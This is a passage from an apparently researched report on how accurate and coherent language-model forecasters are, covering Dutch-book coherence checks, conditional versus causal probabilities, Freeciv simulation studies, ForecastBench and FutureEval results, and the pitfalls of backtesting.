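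FutureSearch's system explained its answer by listing four things that would all have to happen. Someone would have to find treatments that work against more than 200 viruses, after 50 years of failed attempts at a vaccine. The project that prompted the question would have to get its products through trials and approval in time. Millions of people would have to use nasal sprays regularly, or pay for air-cleaning equipment, to avoid a mild illness. And someone would have to measure the result, although the United States doesn't routinely count colds and the pandemic distorted recent figures.

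This is a sensible analysis, and a careful human would probably list the same obstacles after reading the same material. The three forecasts' errors are therefore likely to be highly correlated, and by the formula above, three such forecasts are not much better than one.

The three forecasters could share a mistake about AI in particular. If they all ignored it, their estimates would agree closely and all be too low. The explanation described halving colds in 14 years "without transformative AI acceleration" as an extraordinarily high bar, so it is unclear how much of the 7% allows for that acceleration. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of halving colds is 5% without acceleration and 30% with it, and that the chance of acceleration is 40%. The overall probability would then be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%, about twice the system's 7%.

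Colds might halve without anyone being able to prove it, and the answer would then depend on the resolution criteria for missing data. A low probability could therefore reflect doubts about American health statistics as well as about medicine.

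## Testing whether the model's answers agree with one another

Anyone can check today whether a model's probabilities for 2036 contradict one another. If the model gives a treaty a 60% chance and "no treaty" a 60% chance, at least one of the answers is wrong, whatever happens. Answers that obey the rules of probability are called coherent. Researchers measure how far a set of answers is from coherent by calculating the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against it.

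Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example in which a model forecasting the next day's change in a share price gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to a small move in either direction. Suppose the model had to buy and sell tickets that pay £1 if the event happens, at prices set by those probabilities. A trader could buy a ticket on the fall and a ticket on the rise for 78.33p together, and sell a ticket on "either direction" for 81.67p. If the price moves a little, the trader collects £1 and pays out £1. Otherwise, no ticket pays out. The trader keeps 3.34p in both cases. A set of bets that wins whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that one is possible exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

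### Measuring a contradiction

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built an automated test based on this idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. A language model takes ordinary forecasting questions and writes logically related ones, such as the opposite of a question or a combination of two. A second model call discards any set whose questions aren't related as intended. The forecaster being tested answers each question in a separate session, so it can't adjust its answers to match earlier ones. A program then calculates the largest profit that an arbitrageur, a trader who exploits inconsistent prices, could guarantee.

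They used ten checks. These are the ones that matter most for a scenario tree:

| Check | What coherent answers must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of the same question get the same probability |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Total probability | P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) |

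The earlier tree, in which A was automated AI research and B was an international limit on training, illustrates the conditional check. Suppose a model answers P(A) = 0.5 and P(B | A) = 0.3, but in a third session gives "both A and B" a probability of 0.25. The first two answers imply that this probability should be 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

Paleka and colleagues treat each answer *f* as a price that an arbitrageur can move to a new value *p*. The arbitrageur gains ln(*p*/*f*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)) if it doesn't. The bet on "B given A" is void if A doesn't happen. The arbitrageur chooses the new prices that maximize the total gain in the worst case. Here they are about 0.527 for A, 0.371 for B given A, and 0.195 for both. These prices are coherent because the third is the product of the other two, and they give the same total gain in all three possible outcomes.

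| Outcome | Gain on A | Gain on B given A | Gain on "A and B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both happen | +0.0518 | +0.2116 | −0.2475 | +0.0159 |
| A happens, B doesn't | +0.0518 | −0.1064 | +0.0705 | +0.0159 |
| A doesn't happen | −0.0546 | void | +0.0705 | +0.0159 |

The sure gain of about 0.016 measures how incoherent the model's answers are. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the gain reaches 0.01, so the model in this example fails. A model that answered 50% to a question and 60% to its opposite would produce a gain of roughly 0.01.

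The measure penalises contradictions more heavily near 0% and 100%. If the answers to a question and its opposite are 89% and 1%, they total ten points less than 100%. Answers of 50% and 60% total ten points more, but the sure gain from the first pair is between five and six times as large. This suits AI forecasts with rare but disastrous branches, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters far more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

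### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

Coherence would be much more useful if it predicted accuracy. To find out whether it does, Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview, some with more than one prompt. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions written from news articles. All resolved in the summer of 2024, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The table shows how often o1-mini failed each check, and the correlation across forecasters between the size of the contradictions and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters were more accurate.

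| Check | o1-mini's failures, site questions | o1-mini's failures, news questions | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conjunction | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Total probability | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

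The conditional check did best on the site questions and nearly best on the news questions. One reason may be that it is hard to pass without thinking. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and total-probability checks, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

These correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and models that are better at one task tend to be better at others. Paleka and colleagues also compared the Brier scores on the same two sets of questions with the models' error rates on a standard exam of college subjects, and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The ten checks together predicted the Brier scores only a little better than this exam, which doesn't test forecasting. A good coherence score is therefore weak evidence that one strong model forecasts better than another, though the conditional check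 may be stronger evidence.

Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Anyone can run them on a new model now and compare the results with the model's accuracy once the questions resolve. That will show whether the link between coherence and accuracy holds over several years, though this is still well short of the ten years these forecasts cover.

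### Newer models

The best models have become much more coherent since 2024, at least on problems with a simple structure. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the next-day movements of 98 shares. Their measure is the trader's sure profit divided by the total amount staked, so it isn't comparable with the 0.016 above. It equals the least by which each answer must be allowed to move for the whole set to become coherent. The average was 0.2 percentage points for the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 points for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2.

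The models' Brier scores differed far less, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Some models may have seen the share prices in training, which would have improved their accuracy.

Even GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar added questions that linked two shares or several days. Irrelevant remarks from the person asking also made its answers less coherent. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had an effect, and mentioning a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% was among the most damaging. Some remarks raised the measure of incoherence about tenfold. Anyone eliciting a ten-year forecast should keep opinions and small talk out of the prompt.

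Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a share's movement on a single day two, five and ten years ahead. The incoherence measure was 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 points, compared with 0.2 for the next day. The rise is small in absolute terms, and incoherence didn't get worse between two years and ten. But this is an unusual long-range question, because the best answer for a day in 2035 is much the same as for tomorrow. It involves none of the chains of events that make AI in 2036 hard to forecast.

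Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether newer models' answers obey the law of total probability. In one problem, the model reads conflicting reports about whether a textile plant will close, along with some of the sources' track records. It then answers separate questions about the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a particular newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure if the newspaper is careful or if it is careless. The answers about the newspaper and the two conditional answers together imply a probability of closure, which Potash compared with the direct answer. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, it was equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%.

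Only some of these gaps came from random variation. Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings, and GLM 5.3's contradictions mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging several runs would remove much of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash's contradictions were equally large on average, but many of them persisted in every wording, so averaging can't remove them.

### Branches that don't add up to 100%

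How questions are grouped affects models as well as people, though not always in the same direction. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave two systems 160 short texts, each of which fitted exactly one of three labels (for instance, that the passage supported a claim, contradicted it or left it open). They asked the systems about each label in a separate yes-or-no question, then asked which of the three applied.

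One system was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Its three yes-or-no probabilities added up to 114% on average, and to more than 100% for 159 of the 160 texts. The other was the open model Qwen3.8-27B, whose token probabilities added up to only 71%. In 196 of 480 cases, Qwen leaned towards "no" both when asked whether a label applied and when asked whether it did not. Asking Qwen to state a percentage reduced the average contradiction between a statement and its negation from 29 percentage points to 12, which is another reason to prefer stated percentages to token probabilities.

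Dividing each answer by the total would make the answers add up to 100%, but it wouldn't undo the effect of the question format. After Li and colleagues rescaled the yes-or-no answers this way, those answers still differed from the answers to the three-way question by an average of 10 points for Jev and 9 for Qwen.

Splitting a branch can also change its probability. When Li and colleagues asked Jev about two labels separately, the answers added up to 14 points more than when they asked whether *either* label applied. The same thing happens with people. But people usually give a higher probability to an event when its parts are spelled out, whereas Jev and Qwen gave "the label is Y or Z" a lower probability than "the label is not X", by 5 and 6 points respectively. Corrections for human bias could therefore make a model's answers worse. These were reading tasks rather than forecasts, so the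 safest course is to test the model on the actual branches, first whole and then split in two.

Asking all the questions together can remove most contradictions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a share in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to zero. But Li and colleagues found that putting all the questions in one request made no difference for Jev.

### Conjunction errors

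The best-known test of the conjunction fallacy describes a politically active woman called Linda and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first answer is correct. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that Jev chose correctly all 500 times on the textbook version and wrongly all 500 times on an edited version with the same logic.

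Jev may have learned the answer to a famous puzzle rather than the rule behind it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) gives an example that suggests the same of OpenAI's o1. Given an altered version of the Linda problem, o1 described the classic version and solved that instead. So a model that passes textbook tests of probability may still make the mistakes they test for in a forecast about AI.

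Newer models also make mistakes with conjunctions, but in different directions. Some of Potash's problems asked for the probability that several linked claims were all true. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to assign the combination a higher probability than their other answers implied, as people do, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to assign a lower one. One model could therefore give an AI scenario with dated events too high a probability and another too low a probability, so the same correction would not work for both.

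### Conditional forecasts

Every node after the first in a scenario tree needs a conditional probability, and models have had particular trouble estimating those. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand conditional questions.

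The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden leap. They thought models were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess how the models compared with an average intelligent person. The Institute is working on a better measurement. Until it is available, a model's record on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how much to trust the conditional probabilities in its tree.

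Real events make such forecasts especially hard to score, because if A never happens, nobody learns whether B would have followed.

### Why "B given A" is different from "A causes B"

A policymaker usually wants to know what would happen if the government took an action, but conditional probabilities don't measure cause and effect. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, distinguishes observing an event from bringing it about.

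One of Potash's problems shows how large the difference can be. A laboratory records data on 500 batteries from two production lines. Technicians choose whether to charge each battery slowly or quickly, and the table shows how many keep more than 80% of their capacity.

| | Slow charging | Fast charging |
|---|---|---|
| Older production line | 22 of 108 (20%) | 20 of 113 (18%) |
| Newer production line | 182 of 233 (78%) | 31 of 46 (67%) |
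| All batteries | 204 of 341 (60%) | 51 of 159 (32%) |

Someone who learns that a battery was charged slowly should give it a 60% chance of having lasted, compared with 32% if it was charged fast. But technicians used slow charging mostly on batteries from the newer line, which last longer anyway, so slow charging itself doesn't add 28 points to a battery's chances.

To find the effect of the charging itself, one has to imagine charging all 500 batteries the same way. The older line made 44.2% of them and the newer line 55.8%, so the two rates are

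slow: 0.442 × 20.4% + 0.558 × 78.1% = 52.6%

fast: 0.442 × 17.7% + 0.558 × 67.4% = 45.4%.

Slow charging therefore adds about 7 points. Statisticians write the observed rate as P(*Y* | *X*) and the rate after an intervention as P(*Y* | do(*X*)).

The seven models in Potash's study nearly always got this right. The only errors were one answer each from DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3, which gave the observed rate when the question was about an intervention. But the problem included the table and specified that the production line was the only other factor, and no such table exists for AI in 2036.

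Alexander describes a possible solution in which the model forecasts many combinations of circumstances and compares those that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too much work for a person but feasible for a model. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the list leaves out a circumstance that matters, as it would if the battery table didn't record the production line.

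### Replaying games of Freeciv

The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which rival civilisations found cities, develop technology and go to war. Researchers can rerun a saved game, and *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) shows how this separates the two kinds of question. To find the probability of *Y* given *X*, researchers count how often *Y* followed across many games in which *X* happened without intervention. To find the effect of *X*, they copy a saved game, change one thing, and let the altered copy play on. In pilot tests, they switched a civilisation's government to a republic and added 500 gold to its treasury.

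Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published a larger study in November, also called *ForecastBench-Sim*. They played eight games to turn 60, then continued each one 1,000 times to turn 210 with different random events. If a civilisation loses its capital in 300 of a game's 1,000 continuations, the true probability is about 30%, and a forecast of 40% is about ten points too high. This lets them score forecasts against a probability instead of a single outcome, which could be luck.

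Researchers gave 24 models a written report on each game at turn 60 and asked for probabilities. They then revealed one true fact about what happened later and asked again. When the fact should have moved the probability by more than five points, the models changed their answers in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the changes were often the wrong size, and on average the new answers were no more accurate than the old ones.

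The table compares the models with two simple alternatives that ignore the fact. The typical miss is the square root of the average squared error.

| Forecast after learning the fact | Average squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| The 24 models, on average | 0.119 | 34 points |
| How often the event happens in other games | 0.064 | 25 points |
| The true probability before the fact was known | 0.015 | 12 points |

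No model beat the rate from other games. Most of the models' error came from their first answers rather than their updates. The last row shows that someone who started from the right probability and learned nothing from the fact would have missed by only about 12 points. In a scenario tree, too, a sensible adjustment for a condition can't make up for a poor starting probability.

The comparison puts the models at somewhat of a disadvantage, because they had no access to the outcomes of the other games and the report left out much of what was in the saved game. Lee and colleagues also asked for the lowest available level of reasoning, so the same models might do better with more reasoning.

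Models did better at judging an intervention when the report described how the system worked. Lee and colleagues simulated an epidemic among 5,000 people and added one sentence to the report about a vaccine given to 25%, 50% or 90% of the population. All 23 models that answered every question forecast new infections better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Without the vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat the standard textbook equations for an epidemic, which used only the information in the report. AI policy has no agreed equations, so these results probably overstate how well models would judge AI policies.

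The games also revealed errors that could affect a ten-year forecast. On Freeciv events with a true probability of 5% or less, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%, while the true average was 2%. Some of this gap arises because the researchers picked events they knew to be unlikely, and any imprecise forecaster will look too high on those. For quantities such as the number of cities, the models also gave ranges that were supposed to contain 90% of the possible values, but the ranges contained between 22% and 77%, depending on the model.

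The models' 75th-percentile estimates were especially poor at long range. Outcomes should exceed such estimates a quarter of the time, but 150 turns ahead they did so 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of real American measles outbreaks between 1928 and 1962, with a figure of 82% at 20 weeks. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion study, notes that models can do well in Freeciv by extending real trends but fail when they are too confident that those trends will continue.

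### Coherent answers can still be wrong

A forecast can be coherent and still be wrong about everything. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. A more realistic danger for AI forecasts is a mistaken assumption that affects every branch. If a model overestimates how fast companies can build data centres, its probabilities for revenue, unemployment and regulation may be consistent with one another but all wrong.

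There is still an argument for correcting incoherent answers, because the arbitrageur's gain is also an improvement in the forecaster's logarithmic score. In the example above, replacing 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25 with 0.527, 0.371 and 0.195 improves the total score by 0.016 whatever happens. This guarantee covers only the total. If A doesn't happen, the corrected forecast for A scores worse than the original.

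Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini. Their program generated questions related to the one it had to answer and used the arbitrageur's prices to correct the forecast. The corrected forecasts were more coherent on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably on other checks, and they weren't reliably more accurate.

Forcing the answers to agree can also spread one mistake through a tree. Suppose the model was right that P(A) = 0.5 and P(B | A) = 0.3, but wrong about the 0.25. The arbitrageur's prices raise P(B | A) to 0.371. If the chance of a limit without automated research stays at 0.1, the overall chance of a limit rises from 0.20 to 0.24 because of an error in an answer the tree didn't need. Keeping the first two answers and discarding the 0.25 avoids this, but if the 0.3 was wrong, the error stays in the tree and the answer that could help reveal it is gone.

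Potash's results suggest treating contradictions as a warning of inaccuracy. Within every model, the answers that contradicted the others most were also the least accurate, with average errors two to five times those of coherent answers. But there was no general rule for which answer to believe. When Gemini 3.8 Flash contradicted itself badly, the probability calculated from its separate parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time, compared with only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Over all the problems, the calculated probability was closer less than half the time for every model, so breaking a question into a tree doesn't by itself make the answer more accurate. A forecaster who finds a contradiction should reread the model's reasoning at each node before changing any number, because the model may have misread a date or definition at just one of them.

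## How accurate language models are on questions that resolve within months

Forecasts on questions that resolve within months can now be checked against thousands of outcomes. Two ongoing contests, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval, collect forecasts from AI systems and skilled humans before anyone knows the answers. In the latest results from both, the best AI systems and the best humans are too close in accuracy to tell which are better.

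### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tests AI systems every two weeks on 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. It uses future events because the answers cannot have appeared in any model's training text.

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, explains that half of the 500 questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from share prices, economic statistics and similar records. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a certain period than its recent average. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. The overall score gives the two halves equal weight.

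Systems that enter at different times answer different questions, and some questions are much easier than others, so the Institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's:

adjusted score = (*f* − *o*)² − (*m* − *o*)².

Here *f* is the forecast, *m* is the market's probability on the day forecasts were due, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market. If the market is at 80% and a forecaster says 90%, the adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03 if the event happens and 0.81 − 0.64 = +0.17 if it doesn't.

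Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute fits a statistical model in which each score is the sum of an effect for the forecaster, an effect for the question, and chance. A question that nearly everyone got wrong is treated as hard, so a bad score on it counts less against the forecaster.

The Institute then converts the results to an index, 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score on its ordinary scale. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100, and one who answers 50% every time scores 50. Harford gave the standings in the autumn of 2026. The last column shows them converted back to Brier scores.

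| Forecaster | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary humans | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |
| 50% every time | 50 | 0.25 |

Someone would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% probability to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't. Harford calls this much better than guesswork but a long way from omniscience. Nobody could reach 100, because some of these events really were uncertain when the forecasts were made.

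### The July 2026 result

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones and searches for recent information. Several models then make forecasts, and another model weighs their reasoning.

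For each system, the Institute tested the hypothesis that it was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. A small real difference would often give the same result, so the test doesn't prove they are equal. The Institute says the data fit equal accuracy better than an AI lead.

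The AI systems were further ahead on dataset questions, where seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only those questions. The Institute points out that models have an advantage on these questions because they can look up large amounts of data and work out base rates. An entry can appear on the leaderboard about ten days after submission, so its early ranking depends mostly on very short-range forecasts. In April, Good Judgment had already complained in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the resolved questions leaned towards the shortest horizons.

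Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The Institute considers these questions a better test of judgement because many concern one-off events. In October 2025, the Institute projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The specialised systems matched them about four months before the projected November date.

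### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, replied within days with *Not So Fast*. Its main complaint is that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores come from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters in that round also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. The company has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the facts about the human scores aren't in dispute.

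The age of the baseline matters most for dataset questions, because no current system answered the questions the superforecasters did. The two have to be compared through other models that share questions with each. Suppose an older model scored 0.02 worse than the superforecasters in 2024, and a year later scored 0.02 worse than a new system on different questions. The calculation would rate the new system equal to the superforecasters. If the older model had become less accurate over that year because its knowledge was out of date, this would overrate the new system. The Institute limits the problem by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their knowledge cutoff, but a model can become less accurate before then.

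Market questions avoid this chain because the market price measures their difficulty. But the sample is small. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026, and together they count as much in the overall score as their 521 dataset questions.

Good Judgment also objects to the kind of questions included. It notes that the "market" half includes whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which a sports database can settle. It says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. Questions about AI by 2036 are more like those the clients ask.

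The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and Harford reported in October that it was gathering more human forecasts. Until the results are out, FutureEval best addresses the complaint about the baseline, because humans compete in it again each season.

### Beating the market price

ForecastBench prompts on market questions normally include the market's price from ten days before the deadline. A system can therefore score well by repeating the market's forecast instead of making its own. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, the leading model in October 2025, nearly repeated the prices in its prompts, with a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and those prices.

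In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated that a forecaster who only copied market prices would have scored 70.9 on the market half of the index in August 2026, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Dominus then tested all 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions against the market price. After correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none were significantly better.

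The correction matters because if hundreds of entries try to beat the market, a few will do so by luck. Without it, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that the uncorrected values are fair for these two because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This argument works well for the superforecasters but poorly for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out because it was already leading on much of the same data.

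The superforecasters also had the market price, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But an AI forecast for 2036 will often have no market price to start from, and plain models have done poorly without one. The Institute runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus calculates that their median index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. Even the models given the price would have done better by repeating it unchanged. None of these models could search for news, which made the test harder, and a system that can search should do better.

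*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, similarly found from 25 rounds that the information leading models added to the market price stayed close to zero from 2024 to 2026. In the one round with human data, superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the models.

The *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on American interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. Good Judgment reported that the AI did no better or worse than the market and that, according to the AI's explanations, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Interest rates are a demanding test because traders have a lot of money at stake and leave few obvious mistakes to correct. But matching a market by using market data is a different ability from forecasting where no market exists.

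### Humans against bots on Metaculus

FutureEval gives forecasting programs, or bots, some of the same questions as a team of ten professional Metaculus forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions. Metaculus ran 62 of the bots, and outside developers entered the rest. The professionals answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that no bot could copy them.

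The bot team consisted of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer. Choosing the ten best on the shared questions would have favoured bots that got lucky on the questions used to compare the teams. Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(*b* / *p*),

where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 75%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.75), or about −22. Zero means the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest score on 1 December.

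| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The summer interval is an approximation from Wilson's two-sided p-value of 0.935. It is wide enough that either team could be several points better. Chance could also easily explain the change since spring (p = 0.784), but the improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to attribute to chance. If all the questions had been yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean the bots gave the actual outcomes about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By spring, the difference was about 1%.

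This largely answers the objection about old human forecasts. Good Judgment wrote in July that the Pros were beating the bots "by a large margin". That was true of the results published by then, but the later seasons have made it out of date.

In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, and in summer four did. Bots do better as a team. In spring, the top bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. One likely reason is that different bots misread different questions, and taking the median limits the effect of outlying answers. Adding weak bots makes the team less accurate, and the team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08. Readers should therefore not expect one system's forecasts to be as accurate as the top-ten team's.

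The bots' spring scores also varied by question type, from −5.02 on multiple-choice questions to −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and +3.47 on numerical ones. Multiple-choice questions are the closest in format to a set of scenario branches, but there were only nine of them, so their score is weak evidence of how well the bots handle that format.

### The Metaculus Cup

AI systems also compete against the public in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten reported that humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and a system from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held first place and five of the top ten places in the summer Cup on 20 August, while the tournament was still running.

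De Neufville works with Preseen, but describes these placings as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests. With fifty questions, a few lucky answers can move someone many places. De Neufville's change of opinion is more telling than any single rank. A year earlier, de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but now considers them close.

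### Plain models and specialised systems

Specialised systems with elaborate scaffolds get the best results, but most people asking about 2036 will use an ordinary model. On ForecastBench, ordinary models score more than seven points below the best systems, partly because they have no access to news.

Metaculus's own simple bots allow a fairer comparison, because they all use the same prompt and get a news summary. In spring 2026, for the first time in the series, none of them reached the top ten, and only one, using GPT-5.1, made the top twenty. In the spring Cup, Preseen's system came third and a simple bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants. Many entrants answered only a few questions, however, and the bot also ranked 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them.

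Alexander estimated in November 2026 that general-purpose models were about six months behind the specialised systems and would match top humans by the end of the year. This is plausible, because the models in Metaculus's spring bots are now several generations old, but it is a projection and assumes that the model can search.

The simple bots' prompt includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sound advice for a question that closes in eight weeks, but a model that applies it to AI in 2036 could be badly wrong.

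### Why backtests flatter models

Before 2026, most claims that AI had matched the best forecasters were based on backtests, in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened. Backtests are quick because nobody has to wait for the outcomes, but their results are unreliable if the model has access to those outcomes.

Search is one way that later information can reach a model being tested on past questions. Developers restrict the system to articles from before the forecast date, but search engines sometimes report the wrong date, and websites update old pages. *AIA Forecaster* estimates that 1.65% of its system's search results leaked later information. A system reads many results for each question. If it read 50 and the leaks were spread at random, 1 − 0.9835⁵⁰, or about 56%, of questions would have at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, so the real share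 would be lower.

*AIA Forecaster* reports a Brier score of 0.108 in its backtest, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. A small number of leaks could account for this 0.003 lead. If a leak raises the forecast for an event that happened from 60% to 100%, it lowers the Brier score on that question by 0.16, so one such leak in every fifty questions would be enough. The paper also reports a live test on 64 market questions, but acknowledges that the test was too small to distinguish the system from the market.

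The model's memory is the other source of leaks. Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were told to do this, far larger than the differences between leading forecasters. A model can fail without disobeying the instruction, because knowledge of how a war ended can affect how it weighs arguments even if it never mentions the ending.

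In 2024 Phan and colleagues reported that the program 539 had beaten the human crowd on 177 resolved Metaculus questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. But they had applied Platt scaling only to the program's forecasts, and without it the program scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. The researcher Danny Halawi tested the program on other questions and could not reproduce the result. Critics also suspected that misdated search results had revealed some of the answers.

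Backtests with a strict cutoff can still help developers choose between versions of a system, and some bots built that way have later done well in live contests. However, a claim that a system has matched superforecasters should rest on results from a live contest.

### Ageing knowledge

A model's accuracy also depends on how old its training text is at the time of the question. The Daily Oracle benchmark measured this with questions about news events with known dates over four years. As the models' training text aged, their accuracy fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models relevant articles reduced the decline but didn't remove it.

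These figures come from a backtest, so accuracy may fall partly because the model had read about some of the early events and could recall them, which it couldn't do for later ones. The figures show how accuracy changes as a model's knowledge ages, not how it changes as the model forecasts further ahead. They are a reason to use a new model, as well as new information, each time someone updates a ten-year scenario forecast, rather than keep the same model for years.

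### Accuracy and calibration

ForecastBench and FutureEval rank forecasters by accuracy, and two equally accurate forecasters can be very differently calibrated. The Brier score can be split into three parts to show this:

Brier score = calibration error − separation + base-rate uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events assigned that probability happened. Separation measures how well the forecaster distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the questions.

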